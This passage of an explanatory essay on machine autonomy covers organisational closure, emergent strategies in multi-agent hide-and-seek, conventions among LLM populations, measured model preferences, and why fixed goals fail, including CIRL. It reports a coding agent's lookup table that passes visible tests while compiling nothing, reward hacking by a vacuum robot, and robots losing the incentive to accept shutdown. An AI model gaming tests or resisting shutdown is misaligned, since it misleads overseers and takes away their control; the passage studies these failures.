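2. They make the system a recognisable unit in the space where the processes exist.

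Varela called such a system *organisationally closed*. *A Matter of Time* (2026) explains that the closure lies in the organism's constraints, which are structures that channel matter and energy, as a membrane does. An organism regenerates its constraints through the processes they constrain. It is still open to its surroundings, since every organism takes in food and gives off heat.

A delivery robot keeps its battery charged by driving to a dock, but it produces almost nothing else it needs to run. A factory made its motors, programmers wrote its software, and a technician replaces its wheels. The robot depends on people and factories that don't depend on it, so its network of dependencies isn't closed.

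Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo call the property that the robot lacks *constitutive autonomy*. They distinguish it from *behavioural autonomy*, a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the environment, which a system can have even if a designer determined what the system is. Most engineering definitions, including those that require a machine to work unattended or reach a goal, are about behaviour. These definitions can cover both animals and robots, but Froese and colleagues object that many machines meet them trivially. The constitutive definition is more precise but applies to little besides organisms.

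Froese and colleagues treat behavioural autonomy and an agent's ability to make itself as separate dimensions of autonomy. A bacterium makes itself but has a small repertoire of behaviour, while a self-driving car can cross a city but can't make its own parts. In 2007, they asked whether artificial agents had become more autonomous since the early 1990s. They found that behavioural autonomy had increased, but that the vast majority of research wasn't addressing how an agent's identity could arise from its own operation.

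They left open whether constitutive autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that a system either is autopoietic or isn't. The philosopher Mark Bickhard defines autonomy as actively contributing to one's own persistence, which a system can do more or less. A person with a pacemaker is a problem for Varela's position, because her body depends on a part it can't produce, yet it would be absurd to say that she stopped being autonomous when it was implanted. Vernon and colleagues combine the two views by holding that some systems aren't constitutively autonomous at all, while those that are can contribute to their own maintenance to different degrees.

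### Flames, hurricanes and coloured rings

Self-organisation alone doesn't make a system autonomous in the sense that matters for agents. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture of chemicals in a dish changes colour rhythmically and can form rings that spread outwards. Nothing outside the mixture arranges the rings, but nobody would hold the mixture responsible for them. Wheeler, who also concludes that self-organisation isn't sufficient for an agent's autonomy, cites this reaction, along with slime moulds and foraging ants, to show how widespread self-organisation is.

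A candle flame seems closer to life because it helps to maintain itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour supplies more heat. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) classes flames and hurricanes as non-living systems that organise themselves. It argues that organisms go further, because each constraint in an organism comes from other constraints in the system and helps to generate at least one more.

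Bickhard distinguishes self-maintaining systems by what they can do when conditions change. A candle flame has one way of keeping itself going and can't seek more fuel when the wax runs out, whereas a bacterium running out of sugar can swim in a new direction. Bickhard calls systems that switch between ways of maintaining themselves *recursively self-maintenant*.

*Emergence Explained* defines an autonomous entity more broadly, as a self-perpetuating region of reduced entropy, roughly a pocket of order that sustains itself on a flow of energy. Part of the reasoning is that nothing escapes the laws of physics, so requiring freedom from outside forces may make no sense. But this definition also includes hurricanes, so it is of little help in deciding whether a machine makes its own laws.

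### Does the test exclude all software?

Suppose a program founded a company, hired staff, revised its own aims every year and ignored everyone who tried to direct it. It would still fail the constitutive test as long as people built and repaired the servers it ran on. Because a yeast cell passes the test and this program fails, the test seems to miss much of what people want to know when they ask whether a machine is autonomous.

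*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* defends the exclusion by arguing that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive, that machines have no such intrinsic drive, and that natural agency requires one. Haselager's appeal to a body that must keep itself stable has a similar motivation. The argument explains why a yeast cell has something at stake, but it doesn't show that having something at stake is all there is to self-government.

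For Froese and colleagues, the exclusion is only partial. The program would lack constitutive autonomy but have a great deal of behavioural autonomy, which would matter more to its competitors.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, choose a test that doesn't require life or consciousness. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on its accessible history, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and must influence these in turn. A single-celled organism maintains itself, but they don't regard its behaviour as its own, because its response to light seems to depend on its species and not on what it has learned as an individual. The yeast cell would presumably fail for the same reason. The language models of 2024 failed too, although van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that combining them with an agent architecture and extra modules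 might produce an agent.

Others have tried to achieve closure in software. Varela, Maturana and Uribe published a computer model of an autopoietic system in 1974, and more models have followed. Critics, later including Varela, have argued that computational entities can't, in principle, be autopoietic. A simulated cell's membrane, for example, produces the conditions for the cell's reactions only inside the program, while the computer running the program depends on an outside power supply.

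Egbert and Barandiaran look for closure in behaviour instead of chemistry. In their simulation, a pattern of sensing and moving grows stronger when the robot repeats it and tends to fade when the robot stops. Different habits formed spontaneously and persisted because the robots kept performing them. The robots' senses also shaped their habits, and those formed through vision resembled one another more than they resembled those formed through hearing. This is much nearer to what Smithers asked for, since each habit sustains the activity that sustains it. But the habit maintains itself, not the robot, and the programmers wrote the rule by which repetition strengthens it.

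The OpenLife agents had a cruder substitute for metabolism. Every call to the language model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money would stop running. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks with access to the internet, and none earned enough to keep running before its initial $600 ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In June a stranger bought a book of essays by the agent sami for $5. People also created the agents' accounts and repaired their failures. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the system has organisational closure or is autopoietic.

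Masumori and colleagues found that the agents' spontaneous messages, sent when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, increased steeply after late April. But that was when the researchers replaced a default instruction, which told the agents to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation, with a description of them as "artificial life, living in the real world". The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own development from this change. The agents may have been following their new instructions rather than starting to act for themselves.

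## Have artificial agents developed rules and strategies that nobody wrote?

The OpenLife agents may only have been following their new instructions. A more convincing case of a rule that nobody wrote would meet four conditions:

- No person specified the rule in the program, the instructions or the reward.
- The rule is stable and doesn't vanish after a few lucky trials.
- It guides what the agents do later.
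- The agents didn't simply copy it from their training data.

In the 1990s, Steels worked with robots that competed for energy at a charging station. Suppose two such robots began taking turns at the charger. This would keep both running, so it would be intelligent by Steels's definition, whether the robots had learned it or a programmer had written "leave when the battery is full". To find out which, researchers could search the program for such an instruction and then erase whatever the robots had learned. If turn-taking stopped and took days to return, the robots had probably learned it. If it returned at once, their fixed programs had produced it, though possibly in a way no programmer had foreseen.

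### Six strategies from one reward

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

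Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything. At every later step, the hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Hiders therefore earned 144 points if they stayed out of sight for all 144 scored steps, and 0 if they did so for only half of them. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents got no points for using boxes or ramps.

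The agents learned by playing against one another, and their strategies changed in stages:

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a fort |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the fort |
| 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
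| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Riding a box works because of a quirk in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it grips the box it is standing on, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge, which is good evidence that they hadn't written the last two strategies into the game. The agents probably didn't copy the strategies either, since they learned only from the game's reward.

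The stages appeared in the average of three independent training runs, but they depended on the set-up. When the researchers varied the rooms and starting positions less, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes just ran around using boxes as movable shields. With much smaller batches of experience per training update, the agents never reached the stage of locking the ramps.

For comparison, the team trained other agents without the game and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. These agents moved boxes a lot when the measure of novelty included only the boxes' positions, but much less when it included everything the agents could observe. To get them to move boxes a lot, people had to build a focus on boxes into the reward, whereas competition gave the hiders a reason to learn to use them.

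Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned a rule they could use elsewhere by training them further on five new tasks. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and with the novelty-seeking agents. The hide-and-seek players did best on three tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the agents that started from scratch and ended up only equally good. That is a poor result for agents that had played hundreds of millions of games and built shelters in many of them. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. The strategies clearly guided behaviour within the game, but the agents don't seem to have learned a general rule about protecting things with boxes.

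The agents didn't acquire a new goal either. A hider that locks a ramp is still trying to stay out of sight, as it was when it could only run. Building forts and locking ramps are subgoals. To show that building forts had become a goal in itself, researchers would need to find hiders that kept building forts even when forts no longer hid them.

### A rule without a lawgiver

People greet each other by shaking hands or bowing, though no authority chose these conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether large language models (LLMs) would form such conventions too. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

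The experiment used a *naming game* with 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt didn't mention a population, and the agents got no reward for agreement across the group.

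If all ten letters are equally likely at the start, two agents match one time in ten, and each can expect 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points. Once everyone uses the same letter, each earns 100 every time. The team tested three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, the agents settled on a shared letter, and with all but the oldest, Llama 2, they did so within 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

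Some letters won more often than others, even where single agents showed no preference. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, the figure was 56.3%. The model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The group's interactions amplified this asymmetry, which tests of an agent with no history could not have revealed.

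The team then added agents that always used the other letter. In a population of Llama 3 agents, a committed group of about 2%, or one agent in 48, was enough to overturn a convention. Llama 2 needed as many as 67%. Most conventions lasted when no committed agents were added, but Llama 3.1 populations kept a convention only if it used the stronger letter.

The most serious objection is that the agents might be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules of the game to 14 models and asked whether they recognised it. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that a player should repeat a choice after it succeeds. Fewer, though still many, could predict how the group would converge. Flint Ashery and colleagues had tried replacing the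 letters with random strings, but Barrie and Törnberg reply that the structure of the game is still easy to recognise. They would find a completely new game more convincing. They also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's vocabulary to the last word that matched, which makes later matches on that word more likely by design.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that narrowing the vocabulary helps a pair to agree but may hinder the group. If one pair settles on F and another on J, and everyone sticks to what worked, the group stays divided. They also asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population. Every model said one player, so the models were unlikely to be applying what they had read about conventions in populations. An agent reciting the standard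 solution would have kept the established letter when the rebels arrived.

This reply is convincing about the convention itself, since the 24 agents could not have learned from any text that their group says M. It is less convincing about the habits that produced the convention. In the trials with Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, and it may well have picked up both habits from its training data. Its peculiar reactions to certain histories presumably come from training as well. The researchers wrote the rule that matching earns points. The population supplied only the choice of letter, but that choice is a rule that nobody wrote. It is not a shared goal, because each agent was still collecting points for itself.

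*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), one follow-up study, removed the points from the experiment. With 24 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, three possible labels and no explicit reward, the balance between the labels still broke down. Chance played a smaller part in larger populations. The result weakens the suspicion that the models recite game theory because the prompt describes payoffs, although a model might still recognise a naming game without them.

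Two other studies limited which agents could meet. In the original experiment any agent could meet any other, which makes it hard for separate groups to keep separate conventions. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) kept the ten letters and the payoffs but arranged 16 agents in eight networks, in which each agent interacted with only three neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) also used networks, but with tables of probabilities instead of running models. Each table gives a model's chance of choosing either of two names for every possible memory. If an agent remembers up to five interactions, and each interaction has four possible outcomes, the table needs 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 rows.

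Populations of these tables behaved much like populations of the actual models. An agent can therefore help form a convention just by looking up a row, without working anything out at the time. This doesn't settle the dispute over copying, because the numbers in the table still come from a trained model.

### Do consistent choices amount to values?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the bolder claim that language models had developed values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

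From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the distance between the means into a probability. If a parrot has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of curves predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the choices are coherent.

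Another sign of coherence is the absence of cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Deciding every comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of all sets of three. The rate fell as models grew, and was below 1% in the largest. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers surely didn't intend. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged.

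However, a consistent ranking can come partly from how researchers ask their questions. Models often favour an option because of its position, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. Suppose a model always picks the parrot when it comes first, but only 40% of the time when it comes second. The pooled figure is 70%, so the fitted utilities will show a preference for the parrot, even though the model usually picks the other option when the parrot comes second. Pooling removes the average effect of position, but it can also hide how fragile a preference is. Larger models were more consistent across variations of the same question, though, so this fragility is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

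Researchers have raised the same worry about other tests of what models value. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines studies that use surveys to find out which culture's values a model shares. These studies assume, often without checking, that the answers reflect the model and not the design of the survey. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the preferences models state with those their choices reveal. In one of its problems, a model chooses between two treatment programmes, and the researchers vary the wording to see whether the choice changes. A choice that depended on whether the question counted survivors or deaths would be poor evidence that the model values saving lives.

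*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices less hypothetical by having 20 models pick a task and then do it. The models showed clear preferences among questions from Quora, among work tasks from 44 occupations, and between longer and shorter versions of the same task. They favored explaining concepts and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

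The study supports part of the earlier claim, because more capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. But several models had large position biases, which Wang and colleagues removed statistically before ranking the tasks. They also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, which compared stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence. Measured coherence seems to depend a good deal on the test.

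Neither study fully rules out copying. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resembled one another more, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. A model could absorb a consistent ranking from millions of texts without anyone having specified it, but much of the ranking would still be borrowed. The dislike of tedium that Wang and colleagues found is a better candidate for a preference nobody wrote, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Their most striking result, that nearly every model's favourite questions were "leisure" questions, is harder to interpret. The researchers had inferred these questions from texts that models produced when free to write anything, so choosing the questions and writing the texts may both reflect one tendency to produce certain kinds of text.

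Values should also affect what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* and found the same coherence, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures as competition entries. They told the models that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three other models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes attached to them.

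Over 8,400 pairs, the highly ranked outcome made no detectable difference. The team ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt, to make sure that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
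| Plea to make an effort | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the first because it shows that the models took the sponsor into account. They wrote worse entries when winning would pay for something harmful. They responded to what was at stake, but not in line with their own rankings. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of preferences that motivate a model elsewhere.

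This is strong evidence against treating the rankings as goals, but it covers only one way a goal might affect behaviour. A good translator may work equally hard for a client she admires and one she dislikes, and still have values. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The rankings may therefore guide some later behaviour, mostly where the model is again choosing between options.

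## Why can fixed goals fail in a complex environment?

Whether or not today's language models have goals of their own, future robots may need some. Rolf and Crook (2016), in *What If*, argue for this in three steps:

1. In a complex environment, designers can't list in advance a goal for every circumstance.
2. A robot that works there will meet circumstances missing from the list, and people will expect it to behave sensibly in them.
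3. To do that, the robot must be able to create new goals.

Their main example is a household robot, designed to work indoors, whose owner sends it to a cash machine. It has to cross roads, get through a crowd, join a queue, operate the machine and bring the money home. It may be bad at predicting what pedestrians will do. It may also have no concept of property, because at home it could pick up anything its owner wanted. If it fails to withdraw the cash, it might steal some without recognizing that this is wrong.

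A robot can also get into unfamiliar situations on its own initiative. It might notice that a visitor is hungry and cook them beef burgers, not knowing that they are vegetarian. Or it might learn that its owner dislikes hearing the neighbours' dog bark, and injure the dog while trying to quieten it.

Rolf and Crook admit that no example can prove their first premise. Anyone who describes the trip to the cash machine has thought of it, so a designer could have thought of it too and written the missing rules. Rolf and Crook therefore claim only that such gaps are very plausible, which seems fair. Designers are often wrong about what their systems will do, which is indirect evidence that such gaps exist. For instance, the OpenAI researchers who built the hide-and-seek game didn't expect seekers to ride on boxes.

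The step from the example to the conclusion is weaker. The owner supplied the goal of getting cash, and crossing the road and queueing are subgoals that an ordinary planner can produce. Rolf and Crook accept that planners routinely create subgoals, but say these stay within the design because the designers chose the initial goal. By that standard, much of the trip involves no new goal. The robot lacks a reason not to steal, so the example shows that a robot must be able to evaluate situations its designers never considered. That is a weaker requirement than inventing its own final goals.

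### A value system learned from other people

Rolf and Crook argue that a longer list of ethical rules wouldn't solve the problem. It would be as hard to complete as the list of goals, it would give poor guidance when every option harms someone, and the more rules it had, the more likely they would be to conflict. They propose instead a *social value system*, in which the robot estimates how much future reward each possible state of the world would bring. Some of the reward comes from built-in "egocentric" motivators, such as avoiding pain and keeping itself running. The rest comes from social motivators, such as acceptance, empathy and obedience, which people shape by how they react to the robot.

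When the robot has nothing to do, it predicts which state would be most valuable and makes that its goal. If cakes make its owner happy, it may decide to bake one. When the owner gives an order, the robot estimates the value of the result in the same way before adopting the order as a goal.

Suppose the owner orders the robot to steal cash. Obedience adds 4 to the robot's estimate of the plan's value, the owner's pleasure adds 3, and the expected disapproval of everyone else subtracts 9. The total is −2, so the robot refuses. But a robot that has only been in one house may never have seen anyone object when it took something. It might estimate the disapproval at 0 and the plan's value at 7, and obey. What the robot has learned from people is least reliable in new surroundings, where it most needs guidance.

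Rolf and Crook accept that the robot would have to guess. They also expect it to share some human failings, and cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and the Stanford prison experiment to show how people can behave under social pressure. They discuss what might follow if someone built such robots, but don't argue that anyone should.

Even in this system, the method for choosing goals stays the same. The robot chose the cake, a new goal, by looking for the highest expected reward, as it always does. A fixed method of valuing outcomes can therefore produce goals that no designer listed.

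### Four ways for a goal to fail

"Fixed goals fail" can mean several things, and they don't all have the same remedy.

A fixed goal can fail when an agent meets a situation the goal doesn't cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's instructions to a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can usually rely on law and custom to fill such gaps. A delivery robot whose only goal is to reach the ward by noon has nothing comparable to guide it when a visitor collapses in front of it.

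A goal's wording may also become unclear. Suppose the hospital replaces a ward with a "virtual ward", whose patients stay at home and talk to nurses by video. "Deliver to the ward" could now mean the old rooms, the nurses' office or thirty houses. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that people train to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to produce clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Until then, nobody had needed to specify whether "transparent" meant clear or faithful.

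A clear goal can stop serving its purpose when circumstances change. A robot with a standing order to bring insulin to bed 12 every morning may keep doing so after the patient has left. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, contrasts the goal of having enough paper clips, which an agent can achieve and then drop, with the goal of maximising paper clips, which it can never complete. Limiting the goal to "enough" helps, but the goal can still become outdated, because people may stop using paper before the agent has made its quota.

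Designers often can't measure what they want, so they give the agent a measurable stand-in. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The amount of dirt it collects is a good stand-in for a clean floor only as long as the robot can't make the floor dirty.

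### A compiler that compiles nothing

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a proxy for a goal can differ from the goal itself. They gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of tests that the agent could run as often as its budget allowed. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features in more realistic ways but added no new requirements. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

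One task was to write a compiler, which translates a program from the language C into instructions that a computer can carry out. OpenAI's Codex agent made many attempts, and a search program called AIDE decided which to develop further. Two of them stand out:

| Attempt | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
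| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The lookup table matched the visible test programs to answers that the agent had worked out beforehand with an existing compiler. It couldn't compile any other program. The agent's specification required a real compiler, but AIDE selected only by score on the visible tests. It chose the lookup table over the genuine compiler from earlier in the same run because the table scored higher.

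Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together, like a database program that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. This gap between visible and hidden test scores may reflect limited ability as much as pursuit of the wrong goal, and weaker models tended to have larger gaps. The worst gaps also grew with the size of the task, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size was only a rough predictor.

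A stand-in for a goal can mislead people even if no agent exploits it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source software maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix real problems. The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, and approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the pass rate on automated tests was still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rate. Some rejected changes were badly written, and others broke something else. METR doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would, and the newest model dated from 2025.

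### A utility function that covers everything

A defender of fixed goals can accept all these failures but deny that they happened because the goals were fixed. A utility function that assigns a number to every possible *history*, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end, leaves no situation out. It can give low numbers to histories in which the robot steals cash, drives past a collapsed visitor or takes insulin to an empty bed. It doesn't depend on the meaning of "ward", because it scores what happens rather than a description of it. The robot's behaviour changes with its circumstances while the function stays the same. Dennis makes a similar point about an agent with the unchanging goal of serving humanity, which could make paper clips until there were enough and then switch to something more useful.

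Economists call the equivalent agreement between people a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why nobody can write one. People can't imagine every state, thinking and drafting take time, and a court can't verify some of the relevant facts. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models and finds a complete contract practically infeasible for AI systems.

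If only 20 yes-or-no facts matter in the hospital, there are 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. A history of just ten steps could then unfold in about 10⁶⁰ ways, which is too many for anyone to score one by one.

But a short rule, such as "one point for every paper clip", can assign a value to every possible history. It is very hard to write a rule that assigns the right values. The delivery robot at the broken lift had a function that already covered the patient who asked for help, but it wrongly gave helping her a value of zero, which looked like a gap in the robot's goal.

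Spizzirri disagrees and blames fixedness itself, arguing that a specification becomes dangerous at "closure", when it stops updating in response to the process it governs. Part of the argument relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. If that is right, no utility function represents human values completely. But this objection applies equally to a function that people revise every week. Spizzirri wants agents whose values keep developing through their dealings with people, rather than more frequent revision. Whether anyone can build such agents is still an open question.

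Spizzirri also argues that AI systems change the world in ways that alter what words like "consent" mean, so nobody could have written the right specification beforehand. This is a good reason to keep specifications open to revision. But the argument concerns the limits of our foresight, so the defender's reply still holds in principle, though it doesn't help a designer who has to supply an actual function.

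Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Designers could likewise leave a machine's reward incomplete and revise it later, provided the machine doesn't resist the change.

### Keeping the agent unsure

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) gives a robot the fixed objective of maximising a human's reward, but only the human knows what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two as players in a game who both receive her reward. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might value and updates these probabilities as it watches her act. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to get coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

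In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paper clip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot takes this to mean that θ is below ⅓. Its average estimate of θ is now ⅙, so it expects 90 staples to be worth 90 × ⅚ = 75. The mixed batch is worth only 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

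This gives the human a reason to teach the robot. If θ is really 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make the mixed batch, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

A robot can also ask a person which goal matters most. Suppose the pharmacist has sent the delivery robot with an urgent package, and it reaches a crowded corridor. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that she cares most about speed and 0.4 that she cares most about safety. It can rush, wait for the crowd to clear, or take a penalty of 1 to ask her and then act on her answer.

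| Option | Value if the aim is speed | Value if the aim is safety | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5 |

A robot that adopted the most likely aim would rush, and on average it would do worse than if it waited. Asking is the best option, and it would still be better than waiting as long as the penalty for asking was below 6.

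The result depends on how often the pharmacist is right. If the pharmacist answers correctly with probability *q*, asking is worth 14*q* − 9. That is 3.6 when *q* is 0.9, but if *q* is below about 0.64, the robot would do better to wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) similarly considers a robot that can either act or let a person switch it off. The robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what the person wants and the person is at least somewhat rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about their preferences.

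An overconfident robot therefore loses its reason to ask. With the values in the table, asking is the best option as long as the robot assigns a probability between 10% and 95% to speed being the aim. Above 95%, it rushes without asking. It can be wrong to do so, because its confidence depends on a list of possible aims that a person wrote.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated robots with wrong models of what a human cares about. Robots whose models left out something she cared about obeyed her less than they should have, while robots whose models included irrelevant extras obeyed her more. Such a robot follows an order only if it would be best under at least one of the aims the robot considers possible. Suppose a pharmacist tells a delivery robot to take a slower and busier corridor so that it won't wake the patients in the quiet one. If the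 robot's model includes only speed and safety, her order looks like a mistake.

Blind obedience can also fail. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that works out what a person wants, using an accurate model, does at least as well as one that follows every order, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't switch to manual because a child has pressed the button. For now, though, Milli and colleagues recommend designs that err on the side of obedience.

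The same weakness affects shutdown. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which a programmer's error in specifying the possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something easier to check, such as one small verified module. Spizzirri makes a more basic objection, that the robot is unsure which utility function the human has but can't represent the possibility that she has none.

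CIRL is also hard to compute, because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) showed that complex CIRL games can be solved, but its method needs a model that predicts how people will respond. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes full planning over beliefs as intractable at run time.

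A more basic difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is that CIRL requires designers to list every aim a person might have. Rolf and Crook began from the premise that designers can't list every circumstance. A list of aims is shorter than a list of circumstances, and extra entries do little harm, but the list still limits how cautious the robot can be.

### Which failures call for new goals?

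The household robot can reach the cash machine with new subgoals alone. To avoid stealing there, it needs to know that its owner cares about property or that the law protects it. An agent unsure of its principal's aim has a reason to look for such information about what people value. But if the robot's final goal is only to deliver by noon, information about the collapsed visitor's condition would give it no reason to stop. Someone would have to give it a broader goal, or it would have to acquire one.

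The robot should usually ask about unclear words. If the pharmacist knows what she means by "the ward", the robot can ask her. But if the hospital hasn't yet decided where virtual patients should get their medicines, nobody can answer the question yet, and the robot can wait until people decide.

AIDE ranked its attempts at the compiler by their scores on the visible tests. An agent that invented its own goals but ranked them by the same scores would go wrong in the same way. Better tests are a partial remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task, so people may still have to read the code.

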